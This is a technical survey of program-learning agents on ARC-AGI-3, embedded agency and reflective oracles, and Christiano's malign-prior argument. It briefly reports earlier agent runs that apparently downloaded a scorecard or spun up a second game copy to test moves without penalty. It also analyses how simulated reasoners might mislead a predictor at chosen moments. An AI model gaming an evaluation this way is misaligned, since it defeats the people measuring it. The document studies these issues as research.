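Familiar ideas such as keys, doors and buttons probably help in most games, but they can mislead the agent in others. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some agents applied an unsuitable idea from a game they already knew, and others noticed what an action did but didn't infer a correct general rule from it.

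### Rodionov's ablation

To find out which parts of the loop matter, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a simpler agent:

- The textual variant keeps a written description of the game and doesn't have to maintain a program.
- The executable variant also maintains an environment program and a planner, organised however it likes.
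- The simplification variant adds the prompts to simplify.
- The verification variant adds replay checks that require every cell to match, together with a fixed program layout, templates and other tools.

All four can run Python, so the textual variant can still write a short script and throw it away.

Each variant played each of the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5 at each of two reasoning effort levels, "high" and "xhigh", for a total of 400 playthroughs. The table gives the average scores, with the number of unsolved levels out of 183 in brackets.

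| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

Model and effort usually mattered more than the variant. The average score across variants rose from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest, while the best and worst variants within each setting differed by 5 to 14 points.

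Having to maintain a program didn't reliably help. The executable variant scored lower than the textual one in three of the four settings, including both settings with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, maintaining the program took effort away from solving the game.

The simplification variant beat the executable one by 3.4 to 8.4 points in three of the four settings and lost by 2.9 points in the weakest. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might harm an agent that hadn't yet formed a stable model. The results are weak evidence that simplification helps, because if it made no difference, the simplification variant would still win in at least three of the four settings about 31% of the time.

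The verification variant came first in every setting. If all four variants were equally good, one picked in advance would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. The size of its advantage is much less certain. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, it led the simplification variant by 7.3 points, but the standard error of that lead, calculated from the differences in individual games, is about 5.8 points. In one game it scored 9 and the simplification variant scored 84. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, it scored 4.76 in a game where the simplification variant scored 100, and a change that large in one game moves the 25-game average by 3.8 points.

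The verification variant also cost 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the textual one. Rodionov calculated this by counting tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and weighting each kind by its price.

Rodionov then ran updated versions of the textual and verification variants with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Effort and variant | Score | Unsolved levels | Cost, in millions of weighted tokens |
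|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh, textual | 92.34 | 5 | 32 |
| xhigh, verification | 98.97 | 0 | 91 |
| max, textual | 95.97 | 0 | 31 |
| max, verification | 98.77 | 0 | 103 |

At the highest effort, the textual variant completed every level in 10,111 actions, while the verification variant needed 7,758 and the human baseline was 17,135. The agent therefore did not need a permanent environment program, prompted simplification or compulsory replay to finish these games, though it may have used temporary programs of its own.

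### What the ablation leaves open

All 25 games are public and were released before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models may have seen material about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but a model could still recognise a game from its grid.

In older versions of Rodionov's setup, one agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material for its game. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there without losing points. That agent did not need to learn an environment program because it could run the real game. Rodionov closed these loopholes before the ablation and discarded the earlier results.

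He never tested verification without simplification, so the verification variant's lead could depend on combining the two. The fixed layout and extra tools might also explain part of the lead.

The ablation doesn't directly test a length prior either, because the simplification prompts set no numerical target. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a numerical penalty, but in a neural network that learns its own basic operations instead of a language model that writes Python. The network explains a change between two observations, such as an object moving across a grid, as a sequence of these operations. Training multiplies the error by a fixed factor for each step. With a factor of 1.2, an extra step is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least a sixth.

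That penalty was too strong. The network's score for applying explanations with unfamiliar combinations of operations to new examples fell from 0.976 to 0.160. It had merged separate operations into single ones, which made its programs shorter but their parts harder to reuse. A factor of 0.8, which favours longer programs, still gave a score of 0.956. The network learned its language as well as its programs, but the penalty didn't account for how complicated the language was.

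### Choosing what to test

An agent that plans with λ(h) has no reason to test whether λ(h) is wrong. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) addresses this by recording which parts of a learned program have little supporting evidence. Its agent keeps a Python program and notes in ordinary language, and it counts what has happened to each type of object after each action.

Suppose the player has pushed a door nine times and it opened five times. If the game is deterministic, the outcome must depend on something the program ignores. OPINE-World uses Laplace's rule to estimate the probability of each outcome, which gives 6/11 for opening and 5/11 for staying shut. It then scores how evenly the probabilities are spread, from 0 to 1. The door scores 0.99, so the agent looks for a missing variable. If the door opened exactly when the player held a key, splitting the record by whether the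 player had the key lowers the score to 0.59 with it and 0.65 without it.

The counts also tell the agent what to try next. Each combination of object, action and circumstances gets a priority of

1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (1 + number of trials).

An untested combination has a priority of 1. One that has given the same result nine times has a priority of 0.1.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the public games and completed 20 of the 25, while the language model alone scored 1.5%. Without the counts, OPINE-World scored 58.2% and completed 12 games. Rodionov's first agent scored 63.7% in the same comparison.

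The largest losses came in games where the agent without counts never discovered something it needed. In two games it kept repeating similar moves and left other interactions untested, and in another it failed to model a button properly. A program can pass replay in this situation because nothing in the history contradicts it.

OPINE-World plans with a single Python program, which has to implement one rule. The written notes help because they can hold several possible explanations and the evidence for each. When Courtis and colleagues removed the notes in one game, the agent needed more actions and more rounds of revision early on.

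The best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By 25 July, the top system on the community leaderboard was NVIDIA's NOOA, with a reported score of 85.1% using GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Courtis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol on its own scores 4.6 times as high as Claude Opus 4.8, so NOOA's language model may explain its lead over OPINE-World.

### Weighted laws for a random world

Exact replay doesn't work in an environment with real randomness. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with a survival game in which zombies move partly at random. Its system, OneLife, gets one episode of play and no goals or rewards. A language model explores the game. For each change observed, a language model then writes a small "law" with a condition and an effect. One law might be that a zombie near the player tends to move closer.

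Each law i gives a probability φ_i(v) to the possible values v of whatever it predicts, and OneLife combines all the laws whose conditions hold:

p(v) ∝ Π_i φ_i(v)^θ_i.

OneLife chooses the weights θ_i that make the recorded episode most probable. A law with a weight of 0 has no effect. If two laws with weights of 1 assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to a zombie approaching, the combined probability is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86, while their average is 0.7. Solomonoff's mixture averages because its programs are rival accounts of the whole environment, whereas OneLife's laws are parts of a single account. The fit does not penalize the length or number of laws.

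Khan and colleagues tested whether each system could pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates. The other candidates broke the rules of the game.

| System | True state ranked first |
|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% |
| OneLife without fitted weights | 13.0% |
| OneLife's laws, with the weights fitted by an earlier method, PoE-World | 10.8% |
| Random guessing | 8.5% |
| WorldCoder, which writes one deterministic program | 0.0% |

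OneLife beat the PoE-World method in 16 of 23 scenarios. WorldCoder scored badly here because its deterministic program predicts one exact next state, and random movements make some part of that prediction almost certain to be wrong.

OneLife still ranked the true state first in fewer than one case in five. But its model was good enough for some coarse choices. In all three scenarios tested, it correctly predicted which of two plans would earn more, such as making a sword before fighting zombies or attacking at once. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

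### Programs for other agents' behaviour

Other agents are part of the environment, so a complete environment program has to predict them too. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for short programs that reproduce another agent's actions, citing Solomonoff's theory as the reason to prefer short ones. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, like waiting for a green light before crossing.

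The ROTE method prompts a language model to write many concise Python programs that could explain what another agent has done so far. It gives each program's predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the other actions. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction has probability 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02, so each error lowers a program's log-likelihood by about 5.5 bits relative to a program that predicted correctly. An otherwise good program can therefore survive one slip by the other agent, whereas requiring exact replay would eliminate it. ROTE then averages the predictions of the most probable programs, which makes it a small version of the Solomonoff mixture.

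Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten hand-written behaviours in a grid world, on people acting out the same behaviours, and in a simulated household. It was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, which included a neural network trained to imitate the agents and a language model that predicted actions directly. The programs also transferred to new maps better than the other methods did, though with some loss of accuracy.

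On average, ROTE predicted people's actions in the grid world about as well as other people did. It was better than people at predicting repetitive behaviour, such as moving in an L-shape, but worse at predicting someone who was patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Forcing the programs into a rigid structure of states and transitions reduced accuracy in the household, where the agents had longer tasks and could see only part of their surroundings.

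### How failure appears

A learned program can pass replay and still be wrong about the next level. In one ARC-AGI-3 game that Courtis and colleagues describe, clicking a square changes its colour, and on later levels the click can also change nearby squares. A program in which a click affects only the clicked square fits everything the agent sees at the start, but it predicts wrongly once the agent reaches a level with the extra effect.

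The language model might then add an exception for this level, where a click also changes the square to the left. The program passes replay again, but the next level has a different pattern and needs another exception. A shared rule that reads the pattern from the squares could also work on levels the agent hasn't reached.

Rodionov's verification variant makes some of these exceptions visible. If the agent can't explain part of a grid, it can patch the picture, but the verifier reports every patch as a warning. The verifier doesn't report exceptions hidden in the game rules. A designer could find those by comparing the bits of code added after each surprise with the bits needed to list the surprising observations. If the agent adds 200 bits of code to account for observations that would take 50 bits to list, it has probably memorised them.

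The best check is to score predictions that the agent made before acting, because it can't have fitted its program to an observation it hadn't yet received. Rodionov's plan executor does this at every step. But the prompts in the ablation never mentioned the executor, so the checks required in the verification variant covered only past observations.

An agent can also keep revising a program built on the wrong idea. In a run that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, the verification variant spent 1,008 actions on a first level with a human baseline of 61. He later prompted struggling agents to review their failed attempts, look for overlooked evidence and form a new hypothesis. The score with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort rose from 74.78 to 82.01, but he had also made the game software faster, so the prompt may not explain the whole increase.

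## When the agent is part of the environment it models

Whether a search or a language model produced them, the environment programs so far have all taken the agent's actions as input. In the condition for a program to fit a history,

o(h) = U(q, a(h)),

the actions a(h) come from outside the program q. The program computes what the lamp does after a press, but it doesn't compute whether the agent presses, and nothing that happens in it can change how the agent chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

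A real agent runs on a computer in its environment. Suppose the lamp and the computer share a fuse, and a long series of presses would blow it. A program can represent this by producing no more output or by predicting darkness forever. But no observation can reach the agent after the fuse blows, so its history never contains an example to learn from.

Damage that changes the agent without stopping it is harder to represent. Suppose a power surge would corrupt the computer so that it pressed the button at every step from then on. The planning recursion takes the best action at every future step, so the agent plans as if it could still choose to wait. A program can correct for this by treating every action after the surge as a press. Its forecasts are then correct, but it describes a faulty button instead of a faulty agent.

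A program that simulates the whole room in detail has another problem, because it simulates the agent's computer too. The simulated computer produces its own actions, and the program has to overwrite them with a(h) whenever the two differ.

### Actions as inputs or as data

A joint program assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations, instead of treating the actions as inputs that contribute no factor to the likelihood. Each action then shifts weight toward the programs that gave it higher probability, so the agent can learn about the world from what it does.

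Suppose a factory puts eager agents in rooms with working lamps and reluctant agents in rooms with broken ones, in equal numbers. Eager agents press a button at the first step 90% of the time, and reluctant ones 10% of the time. An agent that doesn't know its own type presses the button.

| | Probability that the lamp works, after a press | After waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Actions as inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
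| Actions as data | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If light is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.6, the first agent waits and the second presses. The second follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be happiest to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and pressing doesn't repair a broken lamp.

A bystander who saw a press would be right to bet that the lamp works. But if every agent pressed because of this calculation, half of them would find a broken lamp, and the group would earn 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. The figure of 0.9 holds only for agents that choose in some other way. A joint program that correctly predicted the calculation would give a press the same probability in both rooms, so the press would not be evidence about the lamp. An agent that treats its actions as data therefore needs a hypothesis that describes its own way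 of choosing.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version of the second approach, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI applies the Solomonoff mixture to the whole sequence of actions and observations, uses it to predict each observation from the history and the latest action, and plans with those predictions. They note that people had usually assumed, without proof, that this agent would fail.

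The agent's actions are evidence about the environment only if some programs connect the two. If each hypothesis instead combined separate programs for the agent and the environment, and its weight were the product of their weights, the agent's choices would change only its beliefs about itself. Its forecasts of observations would be essentially the same as ordinary AIXI's.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a simple environment, equivalent to a lamp that is lit exactly when the agent presses. They prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint mixture never fully learns this rule. The probability it gives to the correct observation keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, and the product of these probabilities tends to zero. AIXI's usual mixture can't fail this way, because it includes a program for the rule, and dominance therefore keeps the product above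 a fixed positive number.

The proof uses a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. As Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, their construction uses the mixture's own predictions to choose the actions. No program could generate the resulting sequence. Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about predicting them, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case. But joint AIXI might never choose these particular actions, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee without showing that the agent would behave badly.

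If the forecasts are rescaled to add up to 1, the mixture learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Since the rescaled forecast of the correct observation approaches 1, the incorrect observation gets almost no probability. The missing probability that caused the original failure must therefore belong to programs that stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to random environments, but the question is open.

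Another mixture keeps joint programs but doesn't count actions as evidence. It turns each joint program into an environment program, then averages these and updates their weights only on observations. Its forecasts dominate those of both joint AIXI and ordinary AIXI.

### The missing hypothesis

Joint AIXI has trouble modeling its own actions because no program in its class computes them. Ordinary AIXI has the same trouble when its environment contains another AIXI. Its mixture covers only environments that a program can approximate from below, and an environment containing a second AIXI isn't one of them. The convergence theorem assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses, so it doesn't apply. Hibbard's agent has this problem too, since its search for λ(h) needs more memory as the history grows, and no loop program with fixed memory can carry out that search forever.

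Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, if each gives the others' actual strategies a positive prior probability. This condition is easy to meet only for small sets of strategies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The example starts with the set of strategies that cooperate until some step t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any mixture of these is also in the set. If the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in it.

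The set has to contain the best replies to its own mixtures from the start. Adding the missing strategy later doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the other player's mixture and therefore that player's best reply, which may also be missing (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*).

### Reflective oracles

A halting oracle would let an agent model every ordinary program, but not another agent with the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced an oracle that answers questions about machines that use that very oracle. Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor applied it to Solomonoff induction and AIXI in the same year. Leike and colleagues then used it to build a class of environments that contains its own best agents:

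1. **Ask about a probability.** A question consists of a machine T, an input x and a threshold p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. In all other cases it may answer at random.
2. **Remove the paradox.** Consider a machine that asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and both answers are allowed.
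3. **Fill in the silences.** Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for those above 0.5. If its answers switch at 0.4, the machine counts as giving 1 a probability of 0.4 and 0 a probability of 0.6. No probability is lost.
4. **Form the mixture.** A machine with the oracle can compute a mixture over all these completed machines. The mixture therefore belongs to its own class and dominates every member of it.
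5. **Choose an action.** If actions a and b have values V(a) and V(b), build a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, this is 0.6. The agent asks whether it is above 1/2 and takes a if the answer is yes. The oracle may answer at random if the values are equal, but then either action is optimal.

The agent's policy now runs on the same kind of machine as its hypotheses, so its hypothesis class includes environments that contain other such agents.

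No computer can answer the oracle's questions exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm proposes approximate answers to the first k questions and runs the machines for k steps to check that the answers are consistent. It then moves on to k + 1 questions, and changes earlier answers if it gets stuck. The answers eventually settle, so reflective AIXI can be approximated in the limit, which is impossible for the original infinite-horizon AIXI on some machines.

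An agent whose prior contains a grain of truth can still play badly if that prior is dogmatic. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues construct priors under which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could win more by playing tails when the first plays heads, but its prior leads it to expect disaster from any deviation. Agents that sample from their posteriors do approach an equilibrium, even in a game they don't know. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper hadn't fully stated or proved a solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original case, in which the players know the game and don't sample, and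 supplies one.

The oracle also removes joint AIXI's difficulty with the copying lamp. Kusum compares the reflective mixture with a hybrid that uses the mixture's own forecasts for the actions and the copying rule for the observations. Without the oracle, nothing guarantees that such a hybrid is in the class, because the mixture's forecasts are too hard to compute. With it, the hybrid is in the class, so the mixture dominates it. The two agree about every action, so dominance limits the mixture's extra loss on the observations:

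2 E[Σ (forecast error)²] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length of the rule and C is a constant that depends on the predictor. If K + C is 100 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 35 on average, however the agent chooses its actions. The bound also covers a lamp that copies the button only 90% of the time. That settles the random case for the reflective predictor, while it remains open for the ordinary one.

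### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

Meulemans and colleagues build a theory of agents that use joint prediction. They replace environments with "universes", which generate both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent keeps one mixture over universes and uses it to predict both its next action and its next observation. It updates the mixture on both, then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, conditioning on each action as evidence.

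This changes what the agent does in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where it plays against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If the agent thinks its twin will match either choice with probability c, cooperation is worth 3c and defection is worth c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − 3c, so it cooperates if c is above 2/3. An agent that treats its action as an input gives the twin's cooperation the same probability whatever it chooses itself, so defection is always worth 1 more.

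The length prior gives the agent a reason to expect other agents similar to itself. If its own code takes 1,000 bits, a universe with a second copy might take only 20 more bits to describe, while one with an unrelated agent of the same size would take another 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes makes the agent's policy and its environment informative about each other. They don't need to assume the similarity, but the theorem guarantees only that it is greater than zero.

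If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents also approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs. Reaching an equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents requires further conditions. To ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, they extend reflective oracles to universes. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses can call the predictor itself, and prove that one exists.

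The theory also assumes that the mixture gives every history a positive probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't condition on an action it was certain not to take. Including one completely random universe is enough to ensure this, but it doesn't make the agent's beliefs about untried actions accurate. An agent that always defects never observes what its twin does when the agent cooperates, so its estimate of c for cooperation can depend indefinitely on its prior.

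The fully planning version of the agent also remains partly outside the universe it models. When it evaluates a policy, it replaces its forecast of its own actions with that policy, so it would still plan as if it could choose freely after the power surge. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, optimises only its next action and uses a model of itself to predict its later ones. It could in principle predict that the surge would leave it pressing forever. Catt and colleagues hadn't shown that Self-AIXI's hypotheses include its own policy, but papers by Wyeth and colleagues and by Meulemans and colleagues show how to ensure this.

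In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described an agent that is only a set of bits on the environment machine's tape, so the environment can rewrite or erase it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

### The cost of location

A program that simulates a whole world can predict what the agent will see only if it also specifies where in that world to read off the agent's observations. This address adds to the program's length.

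Suppose that the laws of physics and the starting state take 1,000 bits, and that the world contains 10^24 Earth-sized planets. A rival program describes only the lamp and its button.

| | World program | Sensor program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 1,000 | |
| Which planet | 80 | |
| Which square metre of its surface | 49 | |
| Which second to start, in 14 billion years | 59 | |
| How to turn the physical state there into observations | 200 | |
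| Rules for the lamp and button | | 300 |
| Total bits | 1,388 | 300 |

The sensor program is 1,088 bits shorter than the world program, so it is 2^1088 times as probable at the start. If the world program predicts the lamp slightly better and saves 0.01 bits per observation, the two become equally probable after 108,800 observations. Without the 188 bits that specify the planet, the square metre and the second, this would take 90,000 observations. Those 188 bits are added only once, but if the agent moves, the world program needs a rule for following the sensor, which could take more bits than a fixed position.

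A description can sometimes replace part of the address. If one planet in a billion has cameras on it, listing only those planets saves about 30 bits. The program then has to define a camera, so it ends up shorter only if the definition takes fewer than about 30 bits or the program needs it anyway.

If the same history occurs at 1,024 places in the world, the mixture adds up the weights of the programs for all of them, which offsets about ten bits of the address length. An agent that keeps only λ(h) counts a single address, so it doesn't get this reduction.

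A program that takes actions as inputs needs a second address to specify where they enter the world. It must also suspend its laws there, so that the agent's arm moves according to a(h) instead of as the simulated computer would have moved it. A joint program doesn't need this exception, but it has to predict the actions, and each action it assigns a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to its data.

Under either treatment, an agent with a short history will probably select something like the sensor program. If the agent's goal concerns anything the sensor doesn't register, such as whether someone in the next room is safe, that program has no variable for the goal to refer to.

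## Programs that contain reasoners with their own aims

After enough observations, a program that simulates a whole world can become more probable than one that describes only the lamp and its button. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that a short program for an agent's history might simulate a world other than the agent's own, whose inhabitants deliberately reproduce the history so that they can later mislead the agent. Researchers call this the malign-prior argument. Both sides of the debate rely only on arguments, and nobody has proved or refuted it.

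### How the argument works

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses an invented programming language to show how the shortest program can be an indirect one. The language works like Python, except that it ignores any letter outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add the command that runs quoted text as code. Even if the new language had no security flaws of its own, most short programs would have those of ordinary Python.

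In the same way, the shortest program for an agent's history might run another world and copy the history from there. Christiano's argument, as Xu presents it, has seven steps:

1. Some short programs simulate worlds in which reasoners arise. One candidate is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules are very short, but its patterns can be very complicated. Evolution is also a simple process, so it probably occurs in many worlds.
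2. The program also needs a rule for its output, such as printing the state of one cell every thousand steps. This is its output channel.
3. Reasoners who discover that their world has simple laws can infer that it has a high weight under a length prior. They can also infer that agents in other worlds may use such a prior to make decisions.
4. The reasoners work out which output channels have short descriptions and take control of those cells.
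5. They simulate other worlds, look for agents whose decisions they would like to influence, and send those agents' observations through the channels.
6. As long as they copy the observations correctly, their program keeps its weight while programs that predict badly lose theirs.
7. When an agent faces a decision that matters to them, the reasoners send something else, and the agent's forecasts change.

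In one of Xu's examples, we are the reasoners. A program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control what that program predicts by moving iron. Describing this channel takes too many bits for it to have much influence, so reasoners would look for simpler ones. Reasoners in the Game of Life might choose cells near those that were on at the start.

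### Counting the bits

Xu estimates the length of a rival program from code golf, the hobby of writing programs in as few characters as possible. Versions of the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. He takes the shortest, adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the output channel, and gets 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The 8 bytes come from his guess that an 8 × 8 square of cells would be enough. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

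He contrasts this with the million or more bytes of information he thinks an agent's observations would contain about its situation, including the fact that it is using a length prior to make an important decision. The comparison makes the rival program look very short, but its length must also include the bits that pick out this agent's history from all the others its reasoners could have sent.

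Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a more careful comparison by Wei Dai. Suppose the agent's world and the reasoners' world have the same laws but different starting states. The two programs then have lengths of about

intended program: K(laws) + K(start | laws) + K(address of the agent)

rival program: K(laws) + K(start′ | laws) + K(address of the simulation)

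where K(start | laws) is the number of bits needed to describe the starting state once the laws are known. Dai argues that the totals are nearly equal, so a civilisation that ran a trillion simulations would far outweigh the real agent.

Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations count for a trillion times as much as one. Kraft's inequality supports him, because the weights of all the addresses in one world add up to at most 1. If the reasoners had already put one simulation at a ten-bit address, which has a weight of 1/1,024, further copies could multiply the simulations' total weight by at most 1,024.

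The world program from the previous section gives a rough idea of what the comparison depends on. It used 1,000 bits to specify the laws and starting state and 388 to locate and read the sensor. Suppose the reasoners choose worlds to simulate by the length prior, so this world still takes 1,000 bits, but they consider only a million of its sensors worth influencing. Choosing one of these sensors takes 20 bits.

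An honest program could use the same shortcut if it contained a definition of a sensor worth influencing. Let d be the length of that definition, and let m be the number of bits lost because the reasoners might never evolve, not want to influence anyone, or choose the wrong channel.

| | Honest, plain address | Honest, with a definition | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and start of the agent's world | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
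| Finding and reading the sensor | 388 | 20 + d | 20 |
| The reasoners' world and output channel | | | 128 |
| Chance that the reasoners do all this | | | m |
| Total bits | 1,388 | 1,020 + d | 1,148 + m |

The rival's bits can appear in either part of the two-part code. If the reasoners choose histories at random, the program can stay at 128 bits, but it assigns this history a low likelihood because they are unlikely to choose it. If their world is deterministic, the program needs a longer description of the channel that carries this history.

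The rival's total is shorter than the plain program's if m is below 240, and shorter than that of the program with a definition if m is below d − 128. Nobody knows how to estimate m or d. Wyeth argues that d can't be much larger than the description length of the reasoners' world. If intelligent life fills that world, an honest program can use the world to define intelligence and then use the definition to find the sensor. The rival might therefore have the shortest total, but probably not by much.

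The reasoners save less under Xu's own figures. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a reference machine that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all other worlds and decisions, the reasoners save 30 to 40 bits, which wouldn't cover the 128 bits for their own world.

All three programs also have to overtake the 300-bit program that describes only the lamp. If m is 100 and simulating the whole world saves 0.01 bits per observation, as before, the rival overtakes it after 94,800 observations, 14,000 fewer than the plain world program needs. An agent with a short history is at little risk from either program.

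To prove the argument for a given reference machine, someone would have to produce a rival program, show that it matches a history and later departs from it, and show that every honest program for that history has a greater total length. To refute it, they would have to produce an honest program and show that all the rivals together have much less weight. Both tasks require showing that no short program of some kind exists, but a search for short programs gives only upper bounds on the shortest length. Both also require a precise definition of a program that contains reasoners.

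### What the reasoners could control

The reasoners may be unable to control the simplest output channels. A program that prints the contents of a cell from the first step has produced a long output before anyone evolves to influence it. Christiano replies that a program that correctly models the agent's environment must also start reading at a late step that is awkward to specify, so both kinds of program face this difficulty. Xu adds that some very large numbers have short descriptions, which could make a late start easy to specify. Wyeth is less sure that a suitable late time has a short description, and credits Abram Demski with noticing the problem.

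A channel could also print faster than the reasoners can simulate the agent. They could compute the observations in advance and broadcast them later. If the laws of their world prevent them from changing a cell that quickly, they would need a slower channel with a longer description.

The reasoners can't tell from inside a simulated world which cells the program prints, so they also have to guess their channel. They can guess several channels, and m includes the chance that every guess is wrong. They might also notice the agent's actions entering their world, which would be some evidence that someone was using their world to make predictions.

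The length prior doesn't penalise computation, but the reasoners have to use their own resources for it. They might prefer to use those resources for something else, especially if they need to simulate the agent's past exactly. Xu replies that they could share computation across many worlds they wanted to influence, and that some civilisations would have far more computing power than others. Wyeth also doubts the motive, because he thinks that caring very much about influence over other mathematically possible worlds may be a philosophical mistake.

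A program that predicts correctly and later makes malign predictions need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. It would be longer if the programmer had to write the switch as an extra instruction, but here the switch follows from the reasoners' plans, which follow from the laws of their world.

Reasoners with different aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu thinks one simple world could have most of the influence, because weight falls so quickly with program length. Reasoners in a hundred equally simple worlds could also share the influence if those in each world tried to exert it with a 1% chance, which would reduce each world's weight by less than seven bits. Wyeth still counts coordination as an obstacle, because reasoners in different worlds may find it hard to reason about each other.

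### The reference machine and the convergence theorem

The choice of reference machine can change the result. A machine with a one-bit command for the reasoners' world would remove most of the rival's 128 bits, and one with a short command for finding decision-makers would make d small. Reasoners can exploit this by concentrating on agents whose machines happen to make the rival program shorter.

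Xu considers choosing the machine at random, using precise historical data that would take the reasoners a lot of computation to simulate, so that they couldn't tell in advance which agents to concentrate on. This fails if some civilisations can simulate the data easily or if different civilisations coordinate. He also thinks a speed prior might help, though a world with very fast reasoners could still get the most weight.

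Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the mixture's total error, which may offer some protection, but it allows reasoners to predict well almost all the time and save their errors for the decisions they care about. For a true program of 1,388 bits, the limit on the summed squared error is about 481, which leaves room for hundreds of completely wrong forecasts. A commenter on Wyeth's post makes a similar case for the safety of a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and another commenter replies that reasoners could save their errors in this way. The theorem may not apply if the world contains the agent and its uncomputable mixture.

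In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the reasoners could steer the process, because he finds it hard to imagine how one member of a collection could reason about a search through the whole collection well enough to direct it. One reply compares a reasoner to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, without needing to know everything the others will say. But an expert can observe the government, while the reasoners have to work out from their own world who might be using it.

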